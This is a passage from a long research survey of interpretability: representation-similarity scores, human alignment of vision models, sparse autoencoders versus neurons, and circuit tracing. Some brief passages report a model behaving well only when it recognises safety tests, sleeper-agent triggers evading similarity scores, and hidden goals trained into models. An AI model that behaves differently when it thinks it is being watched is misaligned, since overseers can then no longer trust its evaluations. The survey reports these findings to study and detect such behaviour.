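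| Cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Goldfish | 7 | 7 | carrot, cat | wolf, cat | 1 |
| Carrot | 9 | 20 | goldfish, cat | goldfish, wolf | 1 |

The overlap is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8. Random lists would give 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours. If k is 1, only the carrot has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 0.2, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. Both models group the three furry animals together, but they differ in which of the three are closest to each other.

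The CKA of these two arrangements is 0.77. Moving the carrot from 20 to 200 in the language model lowers the CKA to 0.55, but every list of neighbours stays the same, so the overlap is still 0.8. Whether two networks count as similar therefore depends on which score is used and on k, and much of the argument in 2026 was about these choices.

### The dispute over convergence

Two unrelated networks can get a high CKA by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level grows with the width of the activations divided by the number of inputs. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

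Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if their representations were not converging.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right images, and compute the best score over all layers again. They repeat this many times and find a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

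(observed score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if this is negative. If the observed score is 0.5 and t is 0.4, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before calibration, CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86. Calibration lowered it to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models still didn't agree on the distances between neighbours. The researchers conclude that capable networks converge on which things are near which, rather than on an overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

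Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph may be only loosely related to it, because the set contains nothing closer. If there are only two cars, both models will pair them. In a set of millions, the vision model may choose another car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. The researchers measured the overlap between one vision model and one language model on sets of different sizes:

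| Images with captions | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

On the larger sets, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so a larger set doesn't always eliminate agreement. The overlap between images and text was also stable when k was kept at 1% of the set. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, and agreement on a group that large shows only that the models share broad categories.

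Longer captions improved the match, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues had found, where better language models match vision models more closely.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore added a global score that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example above, the vision model's tree is a chain that runs dog, wolf, cat, goldfish,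 carrot, and the language model's runs dog, cat, wolf, goldfish, carrot. The trees share two of their four links (wolf to cat and goldfish to carrot), so the score is 0.5.

After calibration, this score generally rose with the size of the models, just as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then required the shared links to have similar lengths too, and gave each one the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

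where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets how much difference is tolerated. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 but only 0.39 for τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, both scores were about 6% of what they had been without the weights. A stricter test always lowers a score, but this one also flattened the increase with size. Larger models seem to agree more on what is related to what, but much less clearly on how far apart things are.

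Shi, Han and colleagues replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), that the spanning tree is less global than it looks. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared. Both shared links in the five-item example are also nearest-neighbour links.

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration of CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and that level can rise faster with model size than the observed score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

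*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. If they ignore any difference that a linear map can remove, agreement may be trivial. A linear map can usually turn one network's activations exactly into another's if the activations for each input contain more numbers than there are test inputs. In the tests by Gröger and colleagues, they contained up to eight times as many. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with flexible translations between networks and algorithms.

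The best-supported finding is that image and text models share broad categories, which are already the easiest concepts for people to name. There is much weaker evidence that they share the fine distinctions a detailed explanation of a network would need.

### Comparing networks with people

Brain scans offer one way to compare networks with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies published since 2023. In most of them, researchers gave a model the same material as people in a scanner and fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain signal. The score is the correlation between the predicted signal and the measured one.

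The reviewers think the studies support the Platonic hypothesis, but the findings about size are mixed. Several studies found that larger language models predict brain activity better. Another study compared each model with an untrained one of the same dimensions, and the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Part of the apparent similarity may therefore come from wider activations, as with CKA. One study found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already brought a model close to the best score, and that getting better at predicting words after that didn't raise the score.

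Researchers can also ask people which things seem similar. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used 1.46 million judgements by 5,301 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and chose the odd one out. To get a network's choice, the researchers found the two pictures that produced the most similar activations and took the third as its choice. If the similarity is 0.7 for the cat and the dog and 0.2 for the other two pairs, the network's choice is the candelabra.

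Guessing would match people a third of the time. The best possible score is about 67%, because people disagree about sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

A network's agreement with people was almost unrelated to how accurately it classified photographs (the correlation was 0.099). Network size and architecture also had almost no effect on agreement, while the training data and objective mattered more. Models trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections of images, agreed better with people. A linear transformation fitted to the human answers also improved agreement on new objects, so the networks had evidently already encoded much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but those related to sport or royalty were not.

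Agreement with people is different from readability. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured readability directly. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of a vision model and nine that activated it very little, then decided which of two new images would activate the unit more. The study collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

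When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and participants did slightly worse on the most recent designs. Computer-generated images made to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped participants less than photographs did. Scores also fell sharply when the two new images activated the unit less extremely, so the 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

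Both studies are now dated. They covered vision models that are tiny by current standards, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested single units rather than features from sparse autoencoders. Whether people can read individual neurons in a language model is a separate question. The studies show that scale alone didn't reliably make the vision models of that period more human-like or more readable.

More recent work has trained networks to match human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, used this procedure:

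1. Transform the activations of a large vision model so that its odd-one-out choices match people's as well as possible.
2. Use this "teacher" to label a huge number of new sets of three images.
3. Fine-tune other vision models to imitate the teacher's labels.

They then collected new human judgements to test the result.

| What the choice depends on | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement among people |
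|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary between two categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, because the test counts the majority's answer as correct and individuals often differ from it. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruits with similar colours or textures before the extra training, and closer to other animals afterwards. The models also became uncertain about the choices that people took longer to make. In 32 of 40 tests, they got better at recognising a class of images from a single example.

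The researchers gave the same test to two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better vision models had before the extra training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained models. This suggests that learning from language wasn't enough by itself to produce human-like similarity judgements. Google has since released stronger models, so the result doesn't show how human-like the best current ones are.

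Developers can therefore train a model to be more like people in this respect, without relying on scale. This training changes which images the model places close together, but it doesn't necessarily make the computation that places them there easier to follow.

### Features that people don't notice

Networks may also rely on patterns that people don't perceive. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They changed the pixels of each photograph in a collection, too slightly for a person to notice, until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the photograph with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to people.

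A new network trained only on these images classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, in a test with ten classes. People would have learned nothing useful from the same images. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that occur with cats in ordinary photographs.

Later experiments suggest that these features are less important and less alien than this implies. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the features are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. That year Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, so they are at least slightly sensitive to such changes.

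In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) give more general reasons why a network might not learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, which an image classifier doesn't have to do. A classifier with one simple task can often rely on a shortcut, such as recognising basketballs by their orange colour. Some training techniques also penalise reliance on single neurons, so a concept may be spread over many. In networks that classify birds, disabling a neuron that appears to represent wings often makes little difference to the answers.

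These reasons apply better to image classifiers than to language models, which perform many tasks and learn from text that people wrote to communicate. Freiesleben and König doubt that people will ever understand the concepts of machine-learning models. But people can understand things they don't perceive. Physicists understand infrared light well, for example, though nobody can see it.

### Teaching machine concepts to chess grandmasters

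Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn a concept that a machine discovered. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in its network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes AlphaZero's preferred plan from weaker ones. They then discarded candidates in two ways:

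- To check that a concept could be taught, they trained another AI system on examples of it and tested whether that system chose better moves in new positions.
- To check that it was new, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27% of the candidates.

They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, which covered three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and finally tried the same number of new positions that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

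| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero planned to attack with the bishop first, to make the opponent advance a pawn, before retreating to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player described another of AlphaZero's plans as "not natural".

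This is good evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts. The study was small, though, and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers had already discarded the concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

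The pupils were also among the best players in the world. They learned from examples, without a definition, so they may have learned to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers could put into words. That would help a chess player more than it would help someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour.

### Why similarity scores can't establish interpretability

A similarity score measures how closely two arrangements of inputs match, not whether people can understand either one. Two copies of the same network have a CKA of 1 and a neighbour overlap of 1, however hard the network is to understand.

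A high similarity score doesn't settle what an activation represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind to machine learning. Suppose a pattern in the brain is active whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The pattern might mean "dog", in which case its response to the horse is a mistake, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse". If two networks both contain such a pattern, their similarity score will be the same on either reading. Landau and Keren argue that researchers should examine what the rest of the system does with the pattern, which requires studying its mechanism.

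Similarity scores are also averages over a set of test inputs. A sleeper agent could match an ordinary model almost perfectly on 1,024 captions if none of them contained the trigger. Even if one did, the average neighbour overlap would barely change.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested more directly whether models that resemble people are easier to read. For each of the nine vision models, they measured how well participants could read its units and how closely its decisions matched human ones. The models with more human-like decisions weren't easier to read. However, the study compared decisions rather than representations, and nine models are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

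A low similarity score is also poor evidence that people can't understand a network. Researchers worked out how one network adds hours using sine and cosine waves, even though people don't add hours that way.

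## Neurons or learned features as the readable units of large language models

The simplest way to explain a language model would be to say what each of its neurons does. Researchers began that way with image models, then mostly switched to the features of sparse autoencoders. In 2026 some of the same researchers returned to neurons. If a model's own neurons are readable, researchers don't need a second network to stand in for it, which removes one possible source of error in the explanation.

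### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In an early image model called InceptionV1, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Superposition explains how such a neuron could be useful. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to keep track of five features: French, code, money, poetry and chess. It can give them five directions in the plane, each of length one and 72 degrees from the next. A later neuron then reads off each feature with

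reading = ReLU(h·direction − 0.31)

where h is the pair of activations.

| Features in the text | French | Code | Money | Poetry | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French and code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French and money | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a French text is about money, the network misses both features and detects code instead. But if each of the five features occurs independently in 1% of texts, two of them coincide in only about one text in a thousand. The network therefore gains three extra features while making such mistakes only rarely. All five features change the first activation, some raising it and others lowering it.

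Experiments on small ReLU networks in 2022 found that training produces overlapping arrangements of features when the features are rare. The experiments used synthetic data, so they showed that superposition can happen but not how much of it large models contain. If large models contain a lot, studying neurons one at a time will not work, and a sparse autoencoder is an obvious tool for recovering the hidden directions.

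In 2023 researchers got encouraging first results by training an autoencoder on a one-layer language model. It split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

That supported autoencoders as a tool but was weaker evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways for a neuron to be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if the feature for French has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the feature for code has (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, although the two directions are orthogonal. The other two involve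 features that don't correspond to directions, and representations that combine parts without having separate features.

### How learned features go wrong

Larger autoencoders often split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Absorption is a worse problem. Suppose a model represents a dog by adding two perpendicular, unit-length directions, "animal" and "dog". An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the usual penalty is 2λ. It could instead represent the dog with a single feature that points halfway between the two directions. This reconstructs the activation equally well at strength √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dog feature that includes being an animal, and the "animal" feature stays inactive on dogs.

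A researcher who checks the passages that activate the "animal" feature will find animals in all of them, so the label looks right. The mismatch appears only in passages that mention animals but don't activate the feature. A feature for dangerous requests could likewise fail to activate on one kind of danger.

Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features and features that change with the random starting weights. Two runs that produce different features can both be useful, but they can't both have found the model's one true set of concepts. Ladner and Althoff found that even with a single autoencoder, replacing a word with a synonym can change many of the most active features.

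Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. This can happen when a few common features account for most of the variance and many rare ones share the rest. Artificial data may be unlike a real model's activations, but the result is evidence against treating good reconstruction as proof that the features are right.

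### What the model loses

When researchers put an autoencoder's reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations, they often report the "loss recovered". If the model's normal loss is 2.0, deleting the layer raises it to 7.0 and the reconstruction gives 2.1, then

loss recovered = (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98%

Deleting a whole layer is a very low bar, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Bushnaq also warns in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the same damage to the outputs may hide more internal destruction in a stronger model. Destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might hardly change its outputs, since the remaining 5% could be enough for most common tokens. The figures are hypothetical, but they show why an average over ordinary text can be misleading.

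Another scale, discussed in Bushnaq's thread, is the amount of training that the damage would undo. If each doubling of training compute lowered the loss by 0.1, the model in the example would have lost the equivalent of half its training compute. In practice, the right conversion from loss to compute is hard to work out for a particular model.

Practical tasks avoid this problem because they let researchers compare an autoencoder directly with a simpler method, which has usually done at least as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that autoencoders sometimes improved probes on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent gain over those methods alone. *Methodological disaster zone* cites AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's behaviour, on which autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

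### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in autoencoders and wanted to know whether they could do anything that simpler tools couldn't. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They chose a task on which they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use anything in the activations, including accidents of the training data, while a probe restricted to a few readable features should have to rely on those relevant to harmful intent.

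They collected activations from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 new prompts of different kinds. Some harmful training prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. The new prompts used other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks, such as giving synonyms.

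The plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

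The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored about 0.002 lower than the probe on the original activation for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for new kinds. So the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases. That loss doesn't explain the whole failure. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even an ideal autoencoder would struggle.

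The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and the team noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two classes so well. Fixing the data also improved the linear probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders. However, other researchers had found similar flaws in data with simpler methods.

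Smith and colleagues also point out that the usual readability score can overstate how readable a dictionary is. Suppose 950 of 1,000 features each recognise one rare pair of words, and the other 50 are unreadable but account for nearly all the reconstruction. The average score is then high, although almost all the feature activity on a typical text is unreadable. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

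### From reverse engineering to practical tasks

The Google DeepMind team reduced its work on autoencoders. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave up the broader aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and proposed judging interpretability research by whether it helps with specific problems. In hindsight, the team thinks it was a mistake to spend much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew what a given error meant for understanding a model.

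Its main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in these tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations related to being tested, then subtracted that direction. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple method. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%, though Google DeepMind doubts this.

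Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones treated as reconstruction error, which suggests that the error isn't just noise. The team also has reasons for pessimism that go beyond autoencoders. Models may spread features over several layers. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour far more complicated than a single next-token prediction.

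In a footnote, the team suggests that networks generally have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also help performance. Interpretability research has made progress on the readable structure but very little on the messy rules. The team is willing to ignore these rules or put limits on their effects, and accepts that its understanding will be incomplete.

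The team still uses autoencoders to look for things nobody thought to ask about. Autoencoders have helped researchers discover that a model has internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or place, and uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. When the question is already clear, the team recommends trying prompts, probes and steering first. It also still studies what fine-tuning changes, models trained to deceive, and the causes of strange behaviour in real models.

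A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical uses of their theories, let alone promised them within ten years. The team partly agrees. It doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and says it can't rule out that such work would succeed with more time and money. The team's change of course therefore shows that a well-funded group with access to leading models no longer expected to reach full understanding soon, but it isn't evidence that full understanding is impossible. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had gone further that year in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messiness to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

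### Neurons get a second look

Autoencoders had looked good partly because earlier studies compared them unfairly with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these studies had measured the output of an MLP block, in which every entry mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the activations of the hidden layer instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the network applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, so it matters which neuron carries what, which isn't true of the output entries.

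The main test was grammar. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

where each term is the lead of the right verb over the wrong one, and the baseline has every neuron at its average. If the lead is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 at the baseline and 3.65 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9.

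The remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features came from how researchers had estimated effects. A better method closed the gap. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number and needs one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, although the model has 458,752 MLP neurons per token. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

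These results undermine a major argument for autoencoders, since neurons give equally small circuits without adding reconstruction error. But all 200 neurons could be polysemantic, so a small circuit isn't necessarily readable.

### The claim that networks are already clean

In a much bolder essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models do one recognisable thing. Cammarata helped make polysemantic neurons famous while at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire.

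Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers and can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations. Each sign is a "pole" and may have its own job. In his main figure, from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then.

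He warns against taking the 90% too seriously, because it depends on where someone sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. At times it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, but the analysis tool looked only at earlier words, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs.

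If neurons are so readable, someone has to explain why researchers once saw tangles. Cammarata's answer for InceptionV1 is that superposition was the wrong diagnosis:

- According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detected a V shape that both have.
- A famous circuit seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found it with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no published second example.
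- The last layer really was a mess, but he blames the design of the network. When he trained versions with newer design improvements and the same size and data, people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

He also trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car, but they didn't pack unrelated concepts together. This is the best evidence in the essay against superposition, because a shortage of neurons should cause it. But the evidence comes from one family of image models, and language models have to store far more unrelated facts.

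For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history explains this combination, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. However, a sufficiently inventive researcher could find a history to connect almost any two things. Watching neurons during training is a fair way to test such explanations, but this isn't possible when auditing a finished model.

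### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, came out in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers deleted the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of what these neurons contribute to ordinary prediction comes from a few strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

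Tigges and colleagues then traced what activated each neuron and how later neurons used its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping by role is sensible, because two topics that look unrelated may need the same computation. It also makes a neuron more likely to count as doing one thing than grouping by topic would. They acknowledge that the label "polysemantic" depends on such choices, and that some neurons really are polysemantic.

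AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways. The first was detection, in which a judge used the description to identify text that activates the neuron. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" is enough to tell passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the neuron also responds to Utah.

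The second test, simulation, was harder. Where the neuron was strongly active, the researchers replaced its real activations with the predicted ones. This undid 73% of the reversible damage from deleting the neuron. For example, if deleting it raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be reversed, the predictions would reverse about 0.006. A merely plausible description shouldn't do so well. In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

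Goodfire has a commercial interest in neurons being readable, since that would make its interpretability work easier to sell. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire has at least changed its mind about its own earlier methods. It used to build on autoencoders, and its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* called them the most successful tools of their kind so far.

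### How many neurons does one token need?

The 92.2% figure is for one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from late November, checked whether it holds more widely. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion weights, must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In every family of ordinary ("dense") models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about twenty times higher.

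| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons at one every five seconds, day and night, would take more than 16 days, and that covers only a single token. Yet Arora and colleagues controlled a model's choice between two verb forms with about 200 neurons. The larger count is for keeping the loss low, which requires getting the probabilities of all possible next words nearly right. An explanation of one choice may therefore be short even if an explanation of everything the model does at that moment is too long to be practical.

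In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts chosen by the router, this model has a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking the neurons differently reduced this to 12% for the same loss, which is still sparse.

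Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also hasn't tested the claim that 90% of poles have one function. Every neuron could have a clear description even if a model needed 286,000 of them per token.

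### Readable parts and new situations

Even then, the network as a whole might be unreadable. Every instruction in a chess program, such as "add these two numbers", is clear by itself, but someone who read a million of them in order would struggle to say why the program gave up its queen. ARC had a similar problem with its 432-weight network, where small errors in the descriptions of neurons added up.

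Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. That can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce an answer together. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda, who finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

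The descriptions may also fail on unfamiliar inputs, where people most need help. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying them on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt. A simple standard would be whether the description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

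Tigges and colleagues' new texts are a partial answer, because the agents had to predict what would activate a neuron beyond the examples in the collection. But they were looking for more examples of what the description already covered. A neuron described as responding to Colorado can pass that test and still do something unexpected in a jailbreak. Weak activations leave another gap, because deleting them does little harm on average, but a rare behaviour could depend on them and hardly affect the average.

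## Tests of circuit explanations and self-reports in large language models

Even a good description of every neuron would not explain how a language model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers can try to trace the computation or read what the model writes about its own reasoning. Both methods tend to produce plausible accounts, so the useful evidence comes from tests that could prove them wrong.

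### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

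In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The researchers tested this by changing features in the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names another state's capital |
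| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for naming a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
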